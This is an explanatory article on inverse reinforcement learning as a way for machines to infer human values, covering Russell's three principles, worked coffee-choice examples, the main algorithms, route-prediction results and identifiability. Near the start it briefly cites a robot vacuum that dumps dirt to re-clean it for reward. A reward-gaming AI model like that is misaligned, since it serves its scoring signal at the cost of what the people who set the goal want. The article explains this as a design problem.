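# Inverse reinforcement learning and human values: what a machine can infer from what people do

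## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why use it to learn human values?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes what a person, an animal or another machine does and searches for the goals that would explain it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it. Engineers have since used IRL to train robots from demonstrations, predict how vehicles will move and recommend routes. Russell has also proposed that machines use it to find out what human beings value.

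The case for that proposal starts with how hard it is to write down a goal. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. A better goal is easy to find for a vacuum cleaner but harder to find for a car. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine, in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), that people say they want "collision avoidance" from a self-driving car. But a car built around that goal drives very slowly, brakes so much that its passengers feel sick, and stops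 in the street for a drifting plastic bag. Programmers can keep adding goals, such as speed and comfort, but the list will still be incomplete.

People also act on values they don't state. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell (2017) compares this to hearing the difference between "cat" and "cut", which nearly everyone can do even though hardly anyone could write down the acoustic rule. If values are like that, people will leave out a lot when asked to state them, and observing what they do may recover some of it.

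### States, actions and rewards

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to brew coffee before she leaves for work. The standard model of choices like this, where one decision leads to the next, is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its *states* are the situations she can be in (at home without coffee, at home with coffee, or on the way to the station), described in enough detail to determine what could happen next. Its *actions* are what she can do in each state, such as brew or leave. Its *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action. If Ana brews, for example, her old machine produces coffee four times out of five.

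The *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of situation and action to represent what Ana values. To use invented numbers, the trouble of brewing might count as −2, drinking the coffee as +5, and an unhurried walk to the station as +0.6. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90% as much as the same reward now. A *policy* is a rule that gives Ana's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation.

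Rewards are immediate, but a sensible person also considers what comes later. In Russell's illustration, someone in a garden gets a positive reward for smelling a rose and a negative one for pricking a finger, but the value of being in the garden depends on whether a wedding or a prison sentence comes next. Q(s,a) takes the future into account. It is the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and then choosing as well as possible. If the rest of Ana's day goes the same way whatever she does, brewing has a Q of −2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.6, and leaving has a Q of 0.6. Brewing is better by 1, even though its immediate reward is negative.

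### Running the problem backwards

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. This works very well in chess, where everyone agrees that a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. IRL reverses the problem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the kitchen, the observer knows how often the machine fails, sees what Ana does each morning, and has to infer how much coffee is worth to her.

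A machine could instead copy Ana's behavior without inferring what she values. Imitation learning, in its simplest form, fits a policy directly to a record of states and the actions Ana took in them. Its advantage over IRL is that it doesn't need to assume she chooses well, but it can fail when circumstances change. If the coffee machine breaks for good, a copy of Ana's policy will keep pressing the button, whereas a program that has estimated how much she values coffee can calculate that the café by the station is worth a detour.

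In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published use of IRL they know of, which relies on this kind of generalisation. Engineers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. So the method scales, at least where the options are easy to list and most people want roughly the same things.

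The same contrast runs through the training of language models. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual first step, teaches a model to reproduce example answers, and as Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, point out, it recovers no explicit objective that anyone could inspect or reuse. They fine-tuned a small model on 4,000 example answers, then inferred a reward from the same examples and trained the model further on that. A judge model preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 79.0 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, and after the second stage the figure was 85.8 per cent. Part of the inferred reward came from another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, so the examples cannot take all the credit. Yet training on those ratings alone, after the same fine-tuning, gave only 73.8 per cent. The examples did carry something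 that copying had left behind. (They came from GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title, so the result concerns the method more than it concerns people.)

Economists have been inferring preferences from choices for much longer. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. IRL extends this idea to sequences of decisions whose consequences are delayed and uncertain. Economists had also made this extension, which they call structural estimation, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields independently developed nearly the same mathematics.

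They illustrate the benefit with Danish car tax. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the rate, so past sales offer little guide to what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated what Danish car owners want from their behaviour under the existing tax, then used that estimate to calculate how they would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide. Without an estimate of what people want, a record of their behaviour could not have supported that forecast or any claim about whether a tax leaves them better off.

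### Every inference needs a behavioural model

An observer can treat Ana's actions as evidence about her values only by assuming something about how her values lead to her actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. Every IRL algorithm needs one, and there are two basic ones.

The first is optimal choice, which means the person takes the action with the highest Q in every state. Ng and Russell assumed this in 2000. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it implies that the person never makes a mistake.

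The second is Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula it borrows. Here better actions are exponentially more likely, but worse ones still happen:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all available actions gives probabilities. The consistency parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0, Ana chooses at random. If brewing is better by 1, she brews on 73 per cent of mornings at β = 1 and on more than 99 per cent at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the model approaches optimal choice. The model sensibly predicts that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

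Running the example in reverse shows how much the inferred value of coffee depends on the assumption about how Ana chooses. Suppose an observer knows every number except that value and sees Ana brew on 73 mornings out of 100. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the estimate is 5, which is correct. With β = 0.5, it rises to about 6.4, because a less reliable chooser must value coffee more to choose it that often. If the observer assumes Ana always chooses optimally, the estimate is about 3.6, because someone who never errs would vary her choice in the same situation only if she were indifferent between the options. The observer can't tell from these mornings which of the three assumptions is right.

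The Boltzmann formula is also ambiguous about why Ana skipped coffee on 27 mornings. Many IRL researchers treat those mornings as slips. Economists usually derive the formula by assuming that the person makes no slips but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as an upset stomach. Rawat and Rust show that, with a suitable assumption about how these unseen influences vary, the choice probabilities take the same form in both accounts and are identical for a single decision like this one. The difference hardly matters for predicting what Ana will do, but it matters a lot for helping her, since a robot that brews coffee on the 27 mornings is either correcting a lapse or handing coffee to someone who feels ill.

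### Russell's proposal

Ng and Russell originally had two uses in mind for IRL, teaching machines skills by demonstration and discovering what a natural system such as an animal is optimising. The ambition to use it to learn human values in general came in 2014. Russell told Quanta Magazine that he was on the Paris metro when it struck him that the purpose of AI ought to be something like the overall quality of human experience. It was unclear how a machine could know what that was. Some months later, while talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he saw that IRL, which dated from 1998, might supply an answer.

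He set the idea out in a 2015 essay for Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, and in 2016 gave it the form of three principles in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* The 2017 paper repeats them:

1. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values as far as possible. It has no purpose of its own, and no built-in wish to protect itself.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those values are, and may never become completely certain.
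3. The machine learns about human values by observing the choices people make.

IRL supplies only the third. The first is there because people can confuse learning what somebody values with coming to value it themselves. Russell illustrates this with a household robot that observes its owner every morning and correctly infers that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot should not then start wanting coffee. If it adopted Ana's reward function as its own, with itself in her place, it would brew a cup and keep it, and it would compete with her for the last portion of beans. Russell intends the robot's objective to be fixed from the beginning as Ana's reward, and the robot to use what it learns about coffee to serve that objective.

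Russell has since relied more on the second principle. He and his colleagues built it into what they now call assistance games, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence singled out this break with fixed objectives when it honoured him in *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025). In October 2026, Russell said that machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what people want are an unattainable goal, as InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported. His remark is consistent with the second principle, which never required machines to reach that goal.

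Russell's Edge essay gives five reasons for thinking the approach could work. People have left an enormous written and filmed record of what they do and what others think of it. Machines can pool what they learn wherever values are shared. Manufacturers will want the problem solved, because a single domestic robot that cooks the cat, an example from the 2016 article, would ruin the industry. Learning values does not look intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. And a machine that starts out very uncertain about human values, and is averse to risk, should consult people at length before it does anything drastic.

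These reasons are not equally strong. The argument from incentives covers failures that customers notice and resent, like the one with the cat. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell himself describes a different kind of failure, in which social media algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable. Companies have profited from those algorithms. The fourth reason seems the most doubtful, because a program can never observe the number Ana attaches to coffee. A program that forecasts rain and then registers sunshine has an error to learn from, but one with a wrong estimate of Ana's number can still make any number of correct predictions about her mornings.

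### The difficulties Russell named

Russell himself repeatedly raised the main objections. People are "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, and computationally limited", as the 2017 paper puts it, so their actions do not always reflect their values. He gives the example of chess, where one player usually loses, but not on purpose. An observer who assumed optimal choice would conclude that the loser was trying to lose. Boltzmann rationality does better because it allows for blunders, but it treats them as random noise, and weakness of will is not random. Under that model, someone who means to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every evening looks like someone who reliably prefers to smoke. Russell thought machines could learn from irrational behaviour only with much better cognitive models of people than either of these. By 2020 he had also told Quanta Magazine that preferences change,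 over a lifetime and sometimes with a mood.

People also differ in what they value and in their circumstances. A better behavioural model does not help with this, because there is no single reward function to find. A robot that serves a household or a city has to mediate between people who want incompatible things, which Russell called a problem for social scientists as much as for engineers.

Some people want to do harm. He wrote in 2016 that some humans "are just plain evil and should be neither helped nor emulated", and a year later he was looking for a way to filter out their values. A machine may still infer those values correctly. If it works out what a burglar wants from the burglar's behaviour, the first principle as it stands would require it to realise those values too.

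## How does an algorithm get from behaviour to a reward function?

An IRL algorithm takes a candidate reward function, works out how someone with that reward function would behave, compares the result with what the demonstrator did, and tries another candidate. Algorithms differ mainly in how they score the comparison and how they break the ties that always arise between candidates that fit equally well. For instance, if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so the candidate fits any behaviour.

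### Winning by a margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell broke ties by preferring the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals most clearly. If a* is the action the demonstrator takes in state s, and a′ is the best of the other actions there, their method for a small, fully known problem maximises

Σ_s [Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a′)] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to two restrictions. No bracket may be negative, because the method assumes optimal choice, and no reward may exceed a fixed size, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the margin. The λ term penalises large rewards. Raising λ, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, leaves rewards in only a few states and so gives a simpler account of the behaviour. Computers solve problems of this form, called linear programmes, quickly.

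The method needs one choice to be clearly best, but people often don't act as if one is. Ana brews coffee on 73 mornings out of 100 and leaves without it on the other 27, so she takes both actions in the same state. If she chooses optimally, she must be indifferent between them, and the margin is zero. In 2006, Nathan Ratliff and colleagues refined the idea by requiring a bigger margin over policies that differ more from the demonstration. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that this still fails when no single reward function makes the behaviour both optimal and much better than every alternative.

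### Matching feature counts

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) set an easier target than finding the demonstrator's reward function. They aimed for a program that would score nearly as well as the demonstrator on that function, even if it never identified the function itself.

One approach assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that someone has listed in advance. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. These totals are the driver's *feature counts*. If the driver's reward is θ₁ per interstate mile and θ₂ per bridge, the total reward for the month is 136.3 θ₁ + 12 θ₂. A program whose routes between the same places have the same feature counts receives the same total reward, whatever θ₁ and θ₂ are.

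Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe the procedure. The program guesses some weights and computes the best policy for them. It then looks for weights under which the demonstrator still does clearly better than every policy found so far, and repeats until there are none. In a simulated highway test, the program learned from one minute of driving. Five features described lanes and shoulders, and ten described the presence of another car in the same lane at various distances.

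The guarantee holds only if the list of features is complete. A driver who also cares about scenery can be worse off with a program that matches only the interstate miles and bridge crossings. Different ways of driving can also produce the same counts. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a program could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that one drive in circles until it reached all 136 miles and 12 crossings. The method also may never recover the reward function, which is what someone trying to learn values needs.

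### Treating reward functions as hypotheses

In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed Bayesian IRL, which keeps every candidate and gives each a probability. Bayes's rule supplies it:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gives to reward function R before seeing any behaviour. P(D | R) is the probability that someone with that reward function would produce the observed behaviour D, calculated using Boltzmann rationality. P(R | D) is the *posterior*, the probability of R after the observer has seen D.

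Suppose Ben orders either tea or coffee every day. The observer initially thinks it equally likely that he values tea above coffee by 1 or coffee above tea by 1, and assumes β = 2. If Ben prefers tea, he orders it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent, and coffee with probability 12 per cent. If he prefers coffee, the figures swap. Each tea order therefore multiplies the odds that he prefers tea by e², about 7.4, and each coffee order divides them by the same factor. After three teas and one coffee, the odds that he prefers tea are e⁶/e² = e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

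If we assumed that the person always chose optimally, this sequence would have a probability of zero under both hypotheses, and the calculation would have no answer. Under Boltzmann rationality, the one coffee makes the tea hypothesis less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the method can learn from imperfect people, which the margin method could not do.

The 55 to 1 ratio compares only two hypotheses, which makes the evidence that Ben prefers tea look stronger than it is. Suppose the observer adds a third hypothesis, that Ben doesn't care which he drinks, and gives all three the same prior. Ben's four orders have a probability of 8.1 per cent if he prefers tea, 6.3 per cent if he is indifferent and 0.15 per cent if he prefers coffee. The posterior for tea drops from 98 per cent to 56 per cent. The orders are strong evidence against a preference for coffee but only weak evidence for a preference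 for tea.

Real problems have infinitely many candidate reward functions, so Ramachandran and Amir's program moves among them at random, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step it must calculate Q for a new candidate, which means solving a full decision problem. Gleave and Toyer (2022) found in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, fifteen years later, researchers had shown Bayesian IRL working only in fairly simple settings. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir also used the Bayesian approach to show that Ng and Russell's older algorithm picks the single most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most states.

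Ziebart and colleagues found a subtler fault in Boltzmann rationality, which works one action at a time. If there are three equally good routes from A to B and two of them share their first road, it splits the probability evenly between the two roads at the first junction. The separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each, although it is no better than they are. The percentages change on the way back, where the routes branch at different points.

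### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues' remedy was to assign probabilities to whole routes and use the feature counts as a constraint. Many probability distributions over routes give an average of 136.3 interstate miles and 12 bridges. From these they took the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The principle comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that a distribution should contain no preference that the evidence doesn't require. It rules out the plan of driving in circles, which crams all the interstate miles into one trip for no reason found in the data. The resulting distribution has a simple form:

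P(route) ∝ exp(total reward of the route)

Routes with equal rewards now get equal probabilities, so each of the three routes from A to B gets a third.

The 2008 method was exact only where actions have certain outcomes, as they nearly do on a road map. Elsewhere it used an approximation that can give the wrong reward. Suppose someone chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a coin toss for 2 or nothing. The two options are worth the same on average, so a Boltzmann-rational person picks each half the time. The 2008 formula applies the exponential to each outcome before averaging. That gives the coin toss a weight of (e² + 1)/2, about 4.2, against 2.7 for the sure reward, and predicts that people gamble 61 per cent of the time. An observer who used the formula on someone who gambles half the time would conclude that the coin toss's prize was worth about 1.5 to them, when it is worth 2.

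The mistake is to count the randomness of the coin as if it were part of the person's choice. In 2010 Ziebart replaced the entropy of whole paths with *causal entropy*:

H = E[ −Σ_t γᵗ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability of the person's action at time t, given the state they are in, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Only the person's own choices contribute, and each depends only on what has happened so far. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the change as removing the environment's "bonus entropy", which had drawn policies towards unpredictable places.

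### The loop, step by step

Maximum causal entropy IRL searches for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature counts. The same calculation produces the weights of the reward function. The program starts with arbitrary weights θ and repeats three steps.

1. **Solve for the policy.** Working backwards from the end of the problem, compute Q(s,a) as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), a smoothed version of taking the best action, and the policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
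2. **Compute the expected feature counts.** Working forwards from the starting state, use the policy and the transition probabilities to find how often the person would be in each situation, and add up the features.
3. **Move the weights.** Add to θ a small multiple of the gap between the observed and the expected counts. If the demonstrator crosses more bridges than the policy does, bridges become more rewarding.

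Ana's kitchen is small enough to do this by hand. Brewing yields 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 discounted cups on average, and she brews on 73 per cent of mornings, so the observed count is 0.53 discounted cups a morning. The algorithm starts with the value of coffee at zero. The policy then brews on 7 per cent of mornings, so the expected count is 0.05 and the gap is 0.48. Multiplying the gap by a step size of 5 raises the value of coffee to 2.4, at which the policy brews on 29 per cent of mornings. Repeating the step raises the value to 4.0, 4.6 and 4.8, until it settles at 5, where the policy brews on 73 per cent of mornings and the gap has closed.

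The third step adjusts the weights by the gap between the counts, which is exactly the slope of the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the weights make the observed behaviour. Each adjustment therefore moves the weights towards those that best explain the data. This gives the same answer as matching feature counts while maximising entropy.

Gleave and Toyer call maximum entropy the most popular formulation of IRL, and researchers are still extending it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to models of very large populations. The method allows for uncertainty about how the person will act, but unlike Bayesian IRL, it returns a single reward function, with no indication of how many others would have explained the behaviour nearly as well. It is the version of IRL that scaled best, but it doesn't give a machine the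 measure of its uncertainty about human values that Russell's second principle requires.

### Why economists have the same equations

Economists derived these formulas decades earlier by a different route. Daniel McFadden worked out the case of single choices in 1973, and in 1987 John Rust (the co-author of the survey) extended it to sequences of choices, in what are called dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, each action has the reward r(s,a) that the economist is trying to estimate, plus a second part, ε(a), that only Ana can see. She takes the action with the highest total, so her 27 mornings without coffee are not slips.

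If the ε terms are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the type 1 extreme value distribution, then averaging over them gives exactly the V(s) and π(a|s) of the first step of the loop. The entropy is the average benefit of the things the economist cannot see. When Ana chooses an action that has probability π, its unseen part is worth −log π to her on average. She leaves without coffee on only 27 per cent of mornings, so when she does, something unseen must have made leaving unusually attractive, by 1.3 on average. When she brews, which is her usual choice, the unseen part is worth only 0.3 on average.

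The resemblance that Rawat and Rust found extends to the computations. Rust's 1988 algorithm, like Ziebart's, searches over reward functions in an outer loop and solves the decision problem in an inner loop.

The two accounts of randomness differ in what they imply about options. Under the shared formula, a state with two equally good actions is worth log 2, about 0.7, more than a state with only one of them. This bonus makes sense for someone whose moods vary, because the second option will sometimes suit them better, but not for someone who merely slips, because a second equally good option gives them nothing new. Ramachandran and Amir's model has no such bonus because it uses the ordinary Q, so the person makes mistakes today but plans as if they will never make another. An observer's estimate of how much someone values having a choice therefore depends partly on which formula the observer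 uses.

### Adversarial IRL and the ant with two working legs

The loop has to solve the whole decision problem in every round, and it needs the transition probabilities. Both requirements are impractical for a robot with many joints. In 2016 Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced guided cost learning to address both problems. It represents the reward function with a neural network, estimates the expected counts from sampled attempts, and improves the policy only a little between reward updates.

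In the same year, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the program's, and the program's policy learns to choose actions that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. GAIL imitates well, but when the policy succeeds, the discriminator gives every action a 0.5 probability of being the demonstrator's, so no reward function can be recovered from it.

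Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest but fixed the form of the discriminator so that a reward function would be left at the end:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

In adversarial IRL, a network learns a function f, which sets the probability that an action came from the demonstrator, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the program's own policy. The program acts for a while, trains D on a mixture of its own actions and the demonstrator's, and then improves its policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. This reward equals f − log π(a|s), so maximising it means collecting f plus an entropy bonus. Adversarial IRL is therefore a form of maximum causal entropy IRL that uses samples instead of exact calculation.

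Without further restrictions, f ends up as the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. Maximising this reward function reproduces the behaviour, but the function is only the policy written in another form. In Ana's kitchen, it would reward pressing the button on the coffee machine, because that is what she usually does. If the machine broke for good, a program with this reward function would keep pressing the button, just like a program that had copied her. It could adapt only if the reward were for having coffee.

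Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The first part, g, is the reward for being in a state. The second part, h, accounts for states that are good only because of what they lead to, such as standing next to a working coffee machine. If the machine breaks, h is out of date but g still holds. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if outcomes are certain, the true reward depends only on the state, and the way the states connect meets a technical condition.

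They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which learned to walk from demonstrations and then lost the use of two legs. Rawat and Rust recount that the policy copied by GAIL failed completely, because it was a set of instructions for four working legs. The reward learned by adversarial IRL still favoured moving forward, and the program developed a new, crawling gait by practising with that reward in the damaged body. Adversarial IRL and GAIL performed about equally well on tasks where nothing changed, so the advantage of a reward function appeared only when the environment changed.

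The ant example is encouraging for human values, but its conditions were favourable. The demonstrator was another program, which Fu and colleagues had trained on a reward function they knew, so its behaviour had none of a person's inconsistency. The proof also requires that rewards depend only on states. People care about acts as well as outcomes, and someone may mind having lied even if everything turned out the same. Rawat and Rust make a similar point about economics, where rewards usually depend on the action itself. They describe a way around this used by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang, who studied readers of serialised fiction. Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero, an assumption that no amount of reading data could have supplied, and measured the other rewards relative to it.

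### What has worked at scale

The largest tests of IRL have been on roads. For the 2008 paper on maximum entropy, Ziebart and colleagues collected location data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They treated each of the more than 300,000 road segments on their map as a state, and described each route with 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

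| Method | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The ranking follows the order in which researchers invented the methods, but the steps are small, and assuming that drivers take the fastest route already gets most of the way. (Rawat and Rust describe the last result as predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths correctly, which is too generous, since the figure is a share of distance.)

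Disagreement among drivers was part of what remained unexplained. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who drove regularly in the city to choose among seven routes for a familiar trip, under six conditions such as rush hour or fresh snow. No route got more than eight votes under any condition, and only six students chose the same route under all six. A single reward function for 25 drivers averages over differences like these.

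*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) used a road map with 200 million states. Its method improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent over a hand-tuned baseline that took the fastest route and added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. "Quality" here means the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the traveller's actual route. For driving worldwide, that share rose from about 43 to about 50 per cent. For mopeds and scooters, in a smaller set of test cities, it rose from about 45 to about 56 per cent. These are large gains for a product that so many people use, though drivers still took a different route on about half of trips.

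Barnes and colleagues also showed that several of the older methods are versions of one algorithm with different values of a parameter, H. The algorithm considers every possible route for the next H steps and assumes the best route after that. Setting H to 0 gives a margin method, 1 gives the Bayesian model of choice, and infinity gives maximum entropy. A value of 10 worked best, and they suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing the next stretch carefully and approximating the rest. But the choice of algorithm made little difference. In the test cities, the best version of each matched between 48.5 and 50.3 per cent of car trips, and for mopeds and scooters the Bayesian model did slightly better than maximum entropy, despite its fault with branching routes.

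Giving the reward function more parameters helped far more. With a simple weighted sum of road features, the algorithm matched 45.5 per cent of car trips in the test cities, against 42.7 for the baseline. When each road segment got its own adjustable reward, the figure rose to 49.3. It is doubtful how much of that extra gain reflects what travellers want. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the algorithm fitted their behaviour by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. This improved the recommendations, but the reward made up for the error in the map rather than measuring how much drivers liked the gate. The algorithm could adjust only the reward function, so it had no other way to correct the error.

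The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and many of them were presumably following a route the app had suggested. In such cases a match may reflect the old recommendations as much as the traveller's preferences. Barnes and colleagues expected to learn some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer, even after filtering out poor data.

Route choice is an unusually convenient problem for IRL. The states and actions are already on a map, a turn nearly always leads where the map shows, engineers can list most of what matters about a road, and millions of people make similar choices every day. No one has a comparable description of the states, actions and outcomes involved in deciding whether to forgive a friend or leave a job. The Google Maps model also takes each traveller's destination as given, so it can learn how people trade time against hills on the way to a hospital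 or a casino, but not why they are going there.

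## How much does behaviour reveal about a person who chooses well?

Suppose Ana never makes a mistake, and an observer has watched her on an unlimited number of mornings and knows exactly how often her coffee machine fails. Her reward function is *identifiable* if such data would single it out, but Ng and Russell acknowledged in 2000 that the data are not enough to do so.

The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of further experiments can rule it out. A person who cares about nothing may happen to behave exactly like one who loves coffee, so a program guaranteed to recognise the indifferent person would have to misjudge the coffee lover.

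Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change Ana's best choice either, because she receives the extra whatever she does. She has to keep receiving it after she leaves the house, since otherwise brewing, which takes a step longer, would earn her more of it. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. Amin and Singh treat rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states and rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 as two ways of writing the same incentives. This ambiguity is harmless while a machine serves one person, but the scale matters once the machine adds up several people's rewards.

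Perfect choices also reveal less than slightly imperfect ones. If Ana always took the better action, she would brew every morning, and an observer who knew every number except the value of coffee could conclude only that it was at least 3.6, so it might be 4 or 400. If she is Boltzmann-rational, an observer who is right about β can recover the correct value, 5, because she slips less often when the gap in value between her options is larger. That observer can also reject the zero reward, under which she would choose at random.

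But that observer knew nearly everything to begin with. Rawat and Rust show that choice probabilities reveal only differences in Q between the actions available in a state:

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

With β = 1, we can infer only one number from Ana's mornings, the difference of 1 between brewing and leaving. That gives one equation, which can't determine three unknowns: the rewards for brewing, drinking coffee and the unhurried walk.

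### Potential shaping

Some of the reward functions that fit Ana's behaviour differ from hers in *when* the reward arrives. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described these in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ana receives a state's potential as added reward when she enters the state and loses it when she leaves, and the discount factor γ makes the two amounts cancel.

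In Ana's case, we can give the state of being at home with coffee a potential of 5 and the other two states a potential of zero. When brewing succeeds, she enters the state with coffee and gains an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the reward for a successful brew rises from −2 to 2.5. When she drinks the coffee and leaves, she loses 5, so the reward for drinking falls from 5 to 0. The middle column of the table shows the result.

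| | Ana's own rewards | After shaping | After shaping and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewing, and the machine works | −2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Brewing, and the machine fails | −2 | −2 | 1.6 |
| Drinking the coffee | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving without coffee | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Q of brewing | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Q of leaving | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Someone with the rewards in the middle column is delighted when the coffee is ready but gets nothing from drinking it. The last column replaces the rewards for a successful and a failed brew with their average, 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.6, and describes someone who just likes pressing the button. All three people have the same Q for each action at home, so they all brew on 73 per cent of mornings, and we can't tell them apart by observing them in this kitchen, however long we watch.

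Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward.

### When two reward functions rank all policies alike

The averaging in the last column is an example of *redistribution over next states*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. Ana loses 2 by brewing, whether or not the machine works. If she lost 1 when it worked and 6 when it failed, the average would still be −2 and she would behave the same way. Results that never occur have no weight in the average, so their rewards can be anything. If nothing Ana can do in this kitchen will start a fire, we can't infer from her behaviour there how much she would mind one.

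Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number and redistribution over next states turns one into the other. Such a ranking compares every way Ana could run her mornings, good or bad, by how much discounted reward it brings her. The theorem applies to a single environment with fixed transition probabilities and discount factor. In that environment, any change to her rewards that isn't a combination of those three will alter her preference between at least two policies.

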